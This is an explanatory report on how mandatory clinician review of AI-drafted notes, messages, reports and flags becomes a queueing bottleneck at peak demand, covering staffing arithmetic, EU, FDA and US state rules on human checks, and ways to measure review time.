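# Human verification bottlenecks in clinical AI workflows under peak demand

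## How a required human check becomes the slowest step

A human verification bottleneck forms when AI systems in a hospital or clinic produce work faster than clinicians can check it. These systems draft visit notes, replies to patients and X-ray reports, flag scans that look urgent, and propose treatments. Law, professional standards or hospital policy often require a clinician to examine these outputs and accept, correct or reject them. The licensed or trained person who does this check, or verification, is the reviewer. A retrospective check happens after the output takes effect and covers either every output or a sample. A prior check must be finished before the output takes effect, so it can delay care while the output waits in a queue for a reviewer.

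### What clinicians check, and how common it is

Draft notes and summaries make up the largest group. An ambient scribe is a program that listens to the conversation between clinician and patient and writes the visit note, which the clinician then reads, corrects and signs. Other tools draft replies to the messages that patients send through a hospital's online portal. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied one of these tools at a large Dutch academic hospital. The clinician saw the patient's message and a draft, and started from either the draft or a blank reply. The software enforced the check by not letting the clinician send the draft straight to the patient.

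The length of an AI output is a poor guide to how long it takes to check. In imaging, a model can draft a report that the radiologist edits much as a senior doctor edits a trainee's. A flag only marks a scan with a suspected urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung, and may move it up the radiologist's list. Treatment recommendations range from a suggested dose to the renewal of a repeat prescription. Epic, which makes the record software in many US hospitals, has released a charting tool that suggests orders from the conversation in the room. A suggested order may be one line long, but checking it properly may mean opening the chart to review the patient's allergies, kidney function and other drugs.

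*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies of clinicians working with AI. In all eleven studies of documentation and administration, a clinician, coder or pharmacist had to review the output and sign it off. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) calls the clinician in this position the "final filter".

Most US physicians now have at least one such tool. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*. Of those who answered the question about their own practice, 72% used AI for at least one task, against 48% in 2024. (The headline figure of 81% adds the 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered.) The shares for the outputs that matter here were:

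| Use in the physician's practice | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Discharge instructions, care plans, progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, medical charts, visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to portal messages | 9% | 19% |
| Assistive diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

These figures are shares of physicians, so a physician who uses a tool once a week counts the same as one who uses it fifty times a day. A hospital can't use them to work out how many outputs will reach its reviewers.

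Other counts also show clinicians adopting AI. Doximity, an online network for US physicians, found that 29% of the physicians it surveyed in January 2026 used voice-based documentation, up from 20% the previous April. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) reported that by November more than half of the physicians in a newer Doximity survey used AI every day. Researchers at Emory University's Rollins School of Public Health found that 62% of 2,784 US hospitals running Epic's software had adopted an ambient scribe by 2025. Use was lower in British general practice, where 14% of the 1,003 general practitioners surveyed in August 2025 for *Ambient AI in primary care* used a scribe. Of those 141 users, 45 saw errors often or always, which is a fair argument for having a human check.

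Question-answering tools have grown even faster. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* covers a study of OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. The platform had 703,265 active clinicians in June 2026, and a third of physicians' queries concerned treatment and management. Clinicians read the answers to their own questions, so no shared queue forms, but the reading still takes minutes from the same people who do the other checks.

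### Why faster drafting leaves the result waiting

When every item has to pass through two steps, the slower step limits the overall rate. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) measured both steps in a 12-hospital US health system. The model finished a draft X-ray report in a median of 3 seconds. The radiologists' average time per report fell from 189 seconds without the draft to 160 seconds with it. A radiologist who did nothing else would go from about 19 reports an hour to about 22. That gain came entirely from the radiologist's saved time, so a model that produced the same draft instantly would not have increased it.

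AI drafts shortened the time clinicians spent writing messages but did not clearly shorten the total time per message. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared replies that kept a reasonable part of the AI's draft with replies that clinicians wrote from scratch. Median writing time was 74 seconds when clinicians kept part of the draft and 88 seconds when they wrote from scratch. But the median time between opening the message and starting the reply was 53 seconds with the draft and 34 without, presumably because clinicians had two texts to read. Total time was 153 seconds for replies that kept part of the draft and 157 for those written from scratch, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Clinicians who started with the draft and then discarded most of it took longest, at 171 seconds.

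Both studies used 2023–24 models, and the X-ray model was tiny by current standards. Better drafts should need fewer corrections, but clinicians still have to open the image or read what the patient wrote. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the live pilots among them, clinicians had to edit nearly every draft, and measured time savings were inconsistent. Epic itself reports an average saving of nine seconds per comment on a test result at one Texas health system.

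AI scribes do better, though they save less time than the speed of the software would suggest. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026) reports that pilots cut documentation time by 31 to 47%, but that clinicians then had the new task of reviewing and correcting what the software wrote. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a multisite study in which clinicians with scribes spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the record for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, a saving of under 3% of those eight hours. They also completed about half a visit more per week, so some of the freed time went into extra visits, each of which produced another note to check.

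Some studies have found faster workflows with AI. Sridharan and colleagues (2026) combined AI-ordered worklists with AI-assisted reports for chest X-rays and found large cuts in both reporting time and turnaround time, the time from the examination or request to the checked result. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that clinicians using an AI scribe in 14 emergency departments finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for admitted patients and 6.0 hours earlier for discharged ones. Both results are consistent with the human check being the slowest step, because AI can speed up the whole process provided it reduces the human minutes in it or gets the right item to a person sooner.

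Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model the first of those conditions mathematically for a team working through a queue. An error that the reviewer misses (an escaped error) can come back later as more human work, which they call rework. In their model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if review time plus expected rework is less than the time the task would take by hand, and only if a large enough share of the tasks goes through the AI. The speed of the draft is not part of the condition. The paper is theoretical, opens with an example from software development, and does not test the model on hospital data. But the condition does little more than compare staff time with and without AI, so it very likely applies to hospitals too.

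Flags save time differently, by changing the order in which scans are read while the amount of reading stays the same. Huang and colleagues also ran a flagging system without showing anyone its alerts. Flags for a collapsed lung were ready a median of 24 seconds after the scan, while the radiologists' own calls to the clinical team came at a median of 24.5 minutes. Nearly all of that gap is waiting and reading, and a flag can shorten it only if other scans are ahead in the queue. How much it helps therefore depends on local conditions. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) applied a queueing model to one site's chest CT scans for lung clots, separating working hours from off-hours. The model matched the observed savings in both periods, but a slight change in its workflow settings could reverse the conclusion on whether triage significantly shortens turnaround.

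### The vocabulary of a queue

A few terms are enough to describe any checking desk:

- Arrival rate: the number of outputs that reach the reviewers per hour.
- Review time: the minutes a reviewer spends on one output, not counting the time the output waits.
- Capacity: the number of outputs the reviewers can check per hour. One reviewer with a review time of 6 minutes has a capacity of 10.
- Utilisation: the work arriving per hour divided by the work the reviewers can do per hour.
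- Offered load: arrival rate times average review time, which gives the number of reviewers the work would keep busy on average.
- Backlog: the outputs waiting for a check at a given moment.

Utilisation is the measure to watch. Below 100%, reviewers can catch up after a busy spell. At 100% or above, work arrives at least as fast as the team can process it, and in Bartolucci and Vivo's model, waits grow without limit for as long as that lasts.

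Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, states that the average number of items waiting equals the arrival rate times the average wait. If 40 outputs arrive per hour and wait an average of 3 minutes (1/20 of an hour), then an average of 40 × 1/20 = 2 outputs are waiting.

The total time outputs spend waiting during a shift equals the number of outputs times their average wait. It also equals the average backlog times the length of the shift. Dividing both by the length of the shift shows that the average backlog equals the arrival rate times the average wait, which is Little's law. The law holds however irregular the arrivals are and whatever order reviewers take them in. Managers mostly use it to infer the average wait without timing any outputs. If 40 outputs arrive an hour and the backlog averages 10, the average wait is 15 minutes. The backlog must be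 averaged over the period rather than counted once, and the result is exact only if the queue is empty at the start and end of the period.

### What a peak is

Much of the variation in hospital workload follows the time of day, day of the week and season. Emergency departments are usually quietest before dawn, fill up through the morning and stay busy into the evening, and their scans and notes follow the same pattern with some delay. Mondays tend to be heavy because clinics reopen to a weekend's worth of messages and referrals. Winter brings respiratory infections, and with them chest X-rays and admissions. Managers can predict these peaks, but not the sudden surges caused by a multi-vehicle crash, an outbreak, or a computer system that releases several hours of stored outputs at once after an outage.

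Peaks also depend on staffing. Ten scans an hour may be manageable at 11 a.m. but too many at 3 a.m., with one radiologist on duty. A peak is any period when arrivals approach or exceed checking capacity, whether because arrivals rose or capacity fell.

AI drafting can make peaks in demand steeper for reviewers. When a person wrote each report, the time it took to write limited how many drafts could reach a supervisor in an hour. Software that drafts in seconds removes that limit, so during the morning rush drafts reach reviewers almost as fast as cases arrive.

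### The example desk

In a hypothetical example, a desk has 5 reviewers, and one of them must check every AI output before it is used. Any reviewer can check any output, a check takes 6 minutes on average, and the reviewers have no other duties. The six-minute figure keeps the arithmetic simple; checks of the X-ray reports and patient messages above took under three minutes. Outputs normally arrive at 40 per hour, rising to 60 per hour during a three-hour peak.

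| | Normal hours | Three-hour peak |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival rate | 40 an hour | 60 an hour |
| Capacity | 50 an hour | 50 an hour |
| Utilisation | 80% | 120% |
| Offered load | 4 reviewers | 6 reviewers |
| Reviewer time available per output | 7.5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Five reviewers can keep up with 40 items an hour. The work occupies four of them on average, and the fifth absorbs small rushes. At 60 items an hour, the work would need six reviewers.

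Daily totals do not show this, because a reviewer who is free at nine o'clock cannot use that time to check a scan that arrives at noon. Over a nine-hour day that includes the three peak hours, the desk receives 6 × 40 + 3 × 60 = 420 outputs and could check 450, so it appears to have spare capacity.

At peak demand, waits get longer, checks get less thorough, or both. If reviewers spend 6 minutes on each output, they clear 50 an hour and the other 10 join the backlog. To keep pace with arrivals, they must average 5 minutes or less per output, either by shortening every check or by giving some outputs only a glance. Even at 5 minutes, utilisation is 100%, which leaves no slack for a brief surge in arrivals or a few slow checks.

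Reviewers can check drafts less thoroughly without being careless. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a minute spent on one draft delays every other task in the queue, so as the queue grows, the reviewer does best to let more low- and medium-risk drafts through unexamined and spend less time on the rest. AHRQ adds a psychological reason, automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough independent scrutiny, which gets worse under time pressure. Errors missed this way may return as rework, possibly to the same five people.

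Long waits are easy to see because the worklist shows the backlog and the timestamps record every delay. Cursory checks are harder to detect because they usually leave the same signature in the record as careful ones. An outside observer can still estimate the review time at the example desk: if five reviewers cleared all 180 outputs within the three peak hours, they spent an average of at most 5 minutes on each, whatever the procedure manual requires.

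## Which AI outputs must be checked, and what counts as a check

No single law requires a clinician to check everything a medical AI system produces. Requirements can come from device regulation, state statutes, licensing boards, malpractice law and hospital policy, and which of these apply depends on what the tool does, where the hospital is and who acts on the output. Whoever runs a checking desk has to determine, for each tool, whether any rule requires a check, who must do it, and whether it must happen before the output takes effect.

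The exact wording of a rule matters because rules that sound alike can require very different amounts of work. Some require a qualified person to examine the case and form a view of it. For others, a signature is enough, and a reviewer can sign in a second. Still others require only that a person be able to intervene, which takes no reviewer time unless someone intervenes.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places heavy requirements on high-risk systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices. In the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the duty of human oversight falls mainly on the company that makes the system, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. These requirements do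 not oblige anyone to examine a particular diagnosis or draft.

The article does require a check before action in one case. When remote biometric identification produces a match, such as by picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm it before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The article has no similar rule for medicine.

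Article 14 sets no minimum review time or staffing level. The closest it comes is requiring that oversight suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26(2) requires the hospital, as the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, as Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* summarises it, and also to give them the necessary support. A regulator could plausibly read "support" to include enough time, but no court has tested that reading because these provisions do not yet apply.

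The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 2 December 2027 for the Act's list of stand-alone uses, which includes emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It also lists 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, so a public hospital should ask its lawyers which date applies to it.

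Article 14 may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the device regulations to a different part of the Act's annex. According to the Petrie-Flom Center (2026) at Harvard Law School, this would exempt AI devices from the high-risk requirements unless the Commission later reinstated some of them. The industry had also wanted an exemption in the Omnibus, but according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026), medical devices did not get one. The device proposal is still advancing. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee backed removing the duplicate requirements, while asking that health institutions have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices (Calea Europeană, *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*). If that version passes, more of the oversight duty could shift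 from the manufacturer to the hospital.

### The FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices and their makers, so it affects the human check only indirectly. Its main document on the subject, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is final but not binding. It explains when software that advises clinicians falls outside the legal definition of a medical device. The software must meet four criteria:

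1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A software maker meets the fourth criterion by showing the inputs, the reasoning and the gaps in the data, but the guidance does not require the clinician to look at any of them.

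The FDA holds that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the fourth criterion for exemption from device regulation, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the recommendation. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease may therefore be exempt, but the same program is a device if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Likewise, a tool that sorts patients with chronic back pain can be exempt, but one that sorts patients with acute back pain after an injury can't. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency still has not defined "time-critical".

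This condition concerns the decision the software is intended for, not how busy the hospital is. A tool for routine decisions stays outside device regulation even if its recommendations arrive at a desk as overloaded as the example desk at its peak. The FDA's reasoning about lack of time seems to apply there too, but the guidance doesn't make the tool's status depend on how long the queue is.

Software that reads images is always a device under the first criterion. A program that summarises the radiologist's own findings may escape enforcement if a professional reviews and finalises the summary, but one that generates the findings from the scan remains under full oversight. The "indications for use" statement in a device's clearance sets out its intended user and purpose. Some limits apply to a whole class of devices. The federal classification for radiology triage software, for example,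 describes a product that works in parallel with the standard of care and does not remove cases from the reading queue. A hospital that stopped reading the scans this software left unflagged would be using it outside its cleared purpose. The FDA polices the manufacturer's claims more than the clinician's conduct, so the hospital would probably face consequences through a malpractice suit.

### US state laws

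State legislatures have written rules that apply directly to clinicians, hospitals and insurers. Five recent ones cover most of the outputs in a typical queue:

| Law | Output | Who checks, and when | What the check involves | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | AI-written messages to patients about their health | Any licensed or certified provider, in practice before sending | Reading and reviewing the message, or else adding a disclaimer | January 2025 |
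| California SB 1120 | Insurers' decisions on whether care is medically necessary | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise, before the decision | Reviewing the case and deciding it | January 2025 |
| Texas SB 1188 | Records made with AI in diagnosis | The practitioner using the AI, with no stated deadline | Reviewing every record to the state medical board's standards | September 2025 |
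| Arizona HB 2175 | Insurers' denials on medical necessity | The medical director, before the denial | Reviewing each denial individually, with independent judgment | July 2026 |
| California AB 1979 | Care informed by AI decision support | A licensed provider, with no stated moment | Keeping the ability to exercise independent judgment | January 2027 |

None of the five sets a minimum time per check or a ratio of reviewers to outputs.

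*California Assembly Bill 3030* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, requires AI-generated clinical messages to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider has read and reviewed them. It does not cover messages about scheduling or billing. Review is therefore optional, and at peak hours a hospital could comply by sending clinical messages unread, with the disclaimer and instructions attached.

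From January 2027 that option looks riskier. AB 1979 forbids hospitals to use AI to "independently perform" any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals (enacted text in GovBuddy, *AB 1979*, 2026). The law clearly allows automated reminders, but it probably forbids an unreviewed AI reply telling a patient to double a dose, even with a disclaimer. Other states have been more permissive. Utah, for example, has granted a waiver that lets AI renew some prescriptions.

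On decision support, AB 1979 is weaker than its summaries suggest. The version that the California Assembly voted on in April, *AB 1979* (2026), barred clinical decisions based solely on AI output and required a professional to exercise independent judgment when reviewing and approving them. The governor signed a version in which hospitals must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional "retains the ability" to exercise that judgment. Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) describes the law as ensuring that a provider "exercises" judgment, which is closer to the April draft. A hospital can fairly argue that it complies if its policy always allows clinicians to override the AI and they have a button for doing so. But a peak so heavy that clinicians have no chance to think about the recommendation would weaken that argument, because they could not use that ability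 in practice.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188* requires practitioners to review AI-made records according to the Texas Medical Board's medical records standards, so they have to read those standards to learn how thorough the check must be. An earlier draft instead required them to review the records to ensure that the data were accurate. The law covers "all records" created with AI, so checking a sample is not enough. It applies when practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations based on the patient's record, so it is less clear that it covers a scribe that only writes up the conversation. Civil penalties are up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and $25,000 for each knowing one.

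The two insurance laws come closest to requiring a real examination. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires the medical director to review each denial "individually" and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. An earlier version banned insurers from using AI to deny claims, but the enacted one never mentions AI, so it applies equally to a denial that a junior employee recommends. Approvals need no such review. If a check took 6 minutes, as at the example desk, one medical director doing nothing else for eight hours could review 80 denials. The new sections don't state whether several directors may share the work, which is the law's most important staffing question for a large insurer.

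California's SB 1120 has a similar gap. Cohen Healthcare Law's *California's "Physicians Make Decisions Act" Regulates the Use of AI* describes professional review of any delay, modification or denial of care. Brown and Grimm's *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025) also includes approvals. An insurer that approves most requests would have a far longer review queue if approvals count, so it should settle the point with its lawyers before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

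These laws matter most where reviewers sign off on cases without examining them. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* describes insurers' reviewers who study the complex cases, glance at the low-risk ones and approve the batch, while the system records a name and a timestamp for each case. The article comes from a company that sells software to health plans and so has an interest in making the problem look large. Still, Arizona's requirement of individual review rules out approving denials in batches.

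### Licensing boards, liability and hospital policy

Clinicians answer to a licensing board whether or not a statute mentions AI. Under April 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US boards, the physician who uses an AI tool remains responsible for the decision. The boards can also enforce some of the new statutes. The Medical Board of California (2024) noted that it would have jurisdiction over physicians who violate AB 3030, and AB 1979 gives it the same power.

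Malpractice law applies after the event, when a court asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonably careful one would have. A signature on an AI draft is evidence that the clinician adopted it. Both accepting and rejecting the AI's advice carry risk. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) gives the example of an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to a needless biopsy. Overriding it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and facing liability for a late diagnosis if the tool turns out to be right. Overriding also takes longer, which gives a reviewer with a long queue another reason to accept.

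California's AB 2575 would have changed who bears that risk. It would have stopped the companies that develop AI decision support, and the hospitals that deploy it, from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause" of the harm, meaning a later act that relieves the earlier party of blame. It would also have protected workers from retaliation for following or rejecting the AI's advice. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons other than the liability rule, including that the labor commissioner lacks the medical expertise to judge retaliation complaints. Vendors in California can therefore still try to blame the reviewer, and having only two minutes for the check gives the reviewer no special defence.

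Many tools are not fully covered by any of these rules. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that hospitals often build their own risk scores for emergency departments without any regulator's involvement, and that the generative AI in primary care is often general-purpose software that no regulator has assessed. A California hospital might, for example, build its own score to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. By the FDA's reasoning, a warning that calls for immediate action looks like a device function, but the hospital may have no clearance to consult. From January, AB 1979 will require that a clinician be able to disagree with the score. Neither rule requires a nurse or doctor to examine each alert within a given time, so the hospital's own policy has to set that requirement.

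That policy needs to be more specific than the statutes. "A clinician reviews all AI output" leaves open whether a pharmacist may check a dose, whether the reviewer must open the chart or the original scan, and whether the output can take effect before the review. The policy should also state what the record must show, because most systems keep only a name and a time by default. But requiring sign-off on everything has drawbacks. Opponents of California's SB 903, a bill on AI in psychotherapy that Newsom also vetoed, objected that it would make clinicians review and sign off on even routine AI activity, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026).

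### Whether the clinician is a good safeguard

All of these rules assume that a clinician who looks at an AI output will catch what is wrong with it. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks most clinicians lack the expertise or the time to do this. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his case. Regulators and hospitals rely on clinicians to play a "corrective role" by spotting errors, adjusting for the particular patient and noticing bias, but researchers have found that clinicians often miss flawed or biased models, even with tools meant to explain the model's output.

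Reviewers miss some errors because they see one case at a time. Price cites an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that did well at the hospital where it was developed but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings. A radiologist at another hospital might catch some of the misreadings, but could not tell from one X-ray that the algorithm was using the wrong evidence. Someone comparing its results across hundreds of patients would find out quickly. Bias against a group of patients is also hard to see in a single case, and it is harder to anticipate because fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 came with information on the racial make-up of their data.

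AI advice can also make the reviewer's judgment worse. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of *AB 1979* (2026) quotes the bill's author, Mia Bonta, on a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when a systematically biased model advised them. Bonta, who wanted to strengthen the human role, concluded that a human in the loop is "not a panacea". AHRQ adds that accurate tools also weaken review, because people who rarely see an error grow less vigilant and may miss the few that occur. Long queues tend to make checks even less thorough, so human review may be weakest when the hospital needs it most.

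Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that requiring a clinician's approval unfairly moves responsibility for the AI's safety from the developer to the doctor, who did not build the system and often can't see how it works. Knight reports that a June 2026 piece in *The Lancet* made a related criticism, that the human in the loop often provides symbolic reassurance and little real protection. If that is right, the check may do harm by making a hospital feel safe enough to skip other precautions, such as testing the tool on its own patients.

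One of the three main arguments for keeping the duty is accountability, because a licensed person can be identified, owes the patient a duty and can lose their licence. This argument holds even if reviewers miss many errors, since an injured patient still needs someone who must answer for the decision. But it is a stronger argument for having a responsible person than for having that person glance at every output, and AB 2575 shows that lawmakers could spread the responsibility to developers and hospitals without removing the clinician.

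Patient trust is another reason for human checks. National Nurses United, a nurses' union, supported AB 1979, arguing that patients trust nurses and that nurses catch errors every day before they reach the bedside. The union has jobs to protect, and its affiliate, the California Nurses Association, sponsored the bill. But nurses do catch errors, and the claim about trust is plausible. It is unclear how much of that trust would survive if patients learned that a check had taken ten seconds.

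The last part, local knowledge, seems the strongest. Senator Becker's office, promoting SB 1120, argued that an algorithm does not fully know a patient's history and needs. This is less true of the history now that newer tools can read the whole chart faster than any doctor, but they still miss what never reaches the chart, such as how ill the patient looks or a daughter's remark in the corridor that her father stopped taking his tablets. A reviewer who knows the patient can catch errors caused by this missing information, but a remote reviewer working through a shared queue usually can't. The argument therefore supports sending outputs to the treating clinician much more than to a central desk.

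In the long term, Price proposes that the FDA and medical organisations test AI as an independent tool, with minimal help from clinicians, and that experts audit random samples after release. Until a tool has passed such a test, nobody knows how many errors would get through without a reviewer, so removing the check would be risky. In the meantime, Price would keep the check and wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear, limited roles, with training and continued monitoring. For a draft reply to a patient, a clinician might check the doses, the allergies and whether the reply answers the question, while a separate audit covers patterns of bias. A task this limited can be finished, and a manager can measure how long it takes.

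## Measuring the human time each AI output needs

The total human time an AI output needs includes any rework it causes, such as taking a patient's call about a wrong dose and correcting the record. A hospital that counts only the time spent checking will underestimate the time needed for a tool whose errors are hard to spot.

### The total-time rule

Bartolucci and Vivo write the whole cost as one sum:

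*human time per output = review time + (probability of an escaped error × rework time)*

The result is an average over many outputs, and the tool saves staff time only if that average is below the time needed to do the task by hand. Suppose that at the example desk a check takes 6 minutes, the reviewer misses an error in 3% of outputs, and each missed error causes 30 minutes of rework. The average is then 6 + 0.03 × 30 = 6.9 minutes per output. If staff would need 8 minutes to write the same document themselves, the tool saves 1.1 minutes, compared with 2 minutes if only review time is counted.

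Review time has to include everything from opening an output to finishing with it. This means finding the chart or scan, reading, correcting, and redoing the work by hand when the draft is unusable. Rework counts no matter who does it. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, it goes back to the same team, but in a hospital it may fall to a ward nurse or the billing office, in which case a log of the reviewers' hours won't include it.

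People also make errors when they do the task by hand, and those errors cause rework too. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models and human staff extracted the same quality measures from hospital records. Nearly half of the disagreements came from human mistakes. A comparison that counts the AI's errors but treats manual work as flawless is biased against the AI.

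Review time and escaped errors depend on each other. Bartolucci and Vivo assume that each extra minute of review catches fewer errors than the minute before, and that some errors survive any amount of review:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

Here r is the review time, p(r) the probability that an error escapes, p₀ that probability with no review, p∞ the part that review can never remove, and κ the reviewer's skill at finding errors. The table uses invented values: 20% of unreviewed drafts contain an error, 2% still do after unlimited review, κ is 0.5 per minute, and an escaped error counts as 30 lost minutes.

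| Review time | Outputs with an escaped error | Expected rework per output | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 20% | 6.0 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 8.6% | 2.6 minutes | 4.6 minutes |
| 4 minutes | 4.4% | 1.3 minutes | 5.3 minutes |
| 6 minutes | 2.9% | 0.9 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

With these values, a two-minute check uses the least staff time but misses three times as many errors as a six-minute one. The rule can show whether a tool saves labour, but it can't set the length of the check, because it counts a missed allergy only as the minutes staff spend correcting it. A hospital should decide how thorough the check must be based on safety, then use the rule to see whether the tool still saves labour.

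### What to record

A review desk needs four numbers for each kind of output: the average review time, how much review times vary, the share of outputs that reviewers correct, and the amount of rework.

The variation matters because a few very slow cases delay everything behind them in the queue. Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026) report figures from 10,344 visits to Stanford's emergency department in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*. When physicians used an AI scribe, they spent an average of 173 seconds per patient on notes during the shift, but a quarter of the visits took more than 242 seconds. Without the scribe, the average was 254 seconds, and a quarter took more than 338. Quick and slow notes both got shorter, so the times varied about as much relative to the average as they did without the scribe. A manager should record the median and the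 time that the slowest tenth of cases exceed, as well as the average.

Corrections should be sorted by importance, since deleting a comma and changing "left breast" to "right breast" both count as edits. Park, Sather and colleagues (2026) did this in *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*. Their tool, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, wrote patient histories from the scanned records that other hospitals sent before a first consultation. Clinicians used it for 62 patients and reported errors in 25 cases (40%). In 13 of those 25, the errors could have affected treatment. For example, one summary named the wrong breast, and another left out a displaced biopsy clip, the marker that shows where the sample was taken.

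The most common fault was omitting parts of the imaging reports, which happened in 13 summaries. To find an omission, the reviewer has to read the original records, which is most of the work the summary was supposed to save. The 40% is also probably an undercount, because it includes only the errors that clinicians noticed and wrote down. Park and colleagues did not time anyone, but the eight people who answered the final survey gave a neutral median rating on whether the tool saved time. One of them wrote that preparing a chart took "about the same amount of time, maybe slightly less". A current model would presumably leave out less than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but a reviewer still can't know that a particular summary is complete without checking the records.

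Rework is the hardest of the four to record because it appears days later as something else, such as an amended report, a second message from the patient or a rejected bill. Someone has to trace a sample of these back to the AI outputs that caused them and note the minutes spent handling them.

The probability of an escaped error needs a separate estimate, which a second clinician can make by re-examining a random sample of outputs that reviewers have already accepted. Estimating a rate near 3% with a margin of error of one percentage point takes about 1,100 outputs, or 110 hours of work at 6 minutes each. A margin of two points cuts this to about 280 outputs and 28 hours, which a five-person desk could fit into its quieter hours over a few weeks.

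### Ways of measuring, and their traps

Most hospitals already have the raw data, because the record system logs when a user opens, edits and signs a document. Epic's log, which Preiksaitis and colleagues used, adds up the time a user is active and treats more than 5 seconds without activity as a break. Typing counts as activity, but silent reading may not. The log may therefore undercount time spent checking more than time spent writing, and so overstate the time AI saves.

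Logs may also record a clinician who checks a draft note against a blood result as reviewing the chart instead of working on the note, so total time in the record is the safer measure. At Stanford, after adjusting for patient differences, the scribe was associated with 72.6 fewer seconds per patient of note-writing during the shift but only 56.6 fewer seconds of total record time. A 9.1-second rise in note-writing after the shift accounts for some of the gap. The margins of error overlap, so part of the gap could be chance, but the pattern recurs in a comparison of over 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians at five US hospitals, apparently the study behind the 13.4-minute saving quoted earlier. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation and 13 fewer in the record as a whole.

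Percentage savings are easy to misuse because they depend on which time is measured. UChicago Medicine's *Studies suggest ambient AI saves time, reduces burnout and fosters patient connection* reports that clinicians using the tool spent more than 15% less time writing notes and 8.5% less time in the record overall than similar clinicians without it. A hospital that applied the first figure to all time in the record would estimate nearly twice the real saving.

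Where a system does not log active time, the gap between one closed case and the next gives a rough review time. If a reviewer signs reports at 12:04, 12:10 and 12:15, the last two took about 6 and 5 minutes. This works only while cases are waiting, since in quiet hours the gap includes idle time. It also fails when a reviewer reads many cases and then signs them all at once. At peak, when the queue never empties, the gaps measure the actual pace of review, including phone calls and interruptions, which is the number a staffing plan needs.

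An observer can time work the logs miss, such as a reviewer's call to the ward about a patient. Observation is expensive, and people may check more carefully when someone is watching, so it is probably best used to time a few dozen cases and check the logs against them. Researchers can also time staged visits. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation in primary care, documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2% with an AI scribe, but the whole visit, including the time spent reviewing and editing the AI's note, was not significantly shorter.

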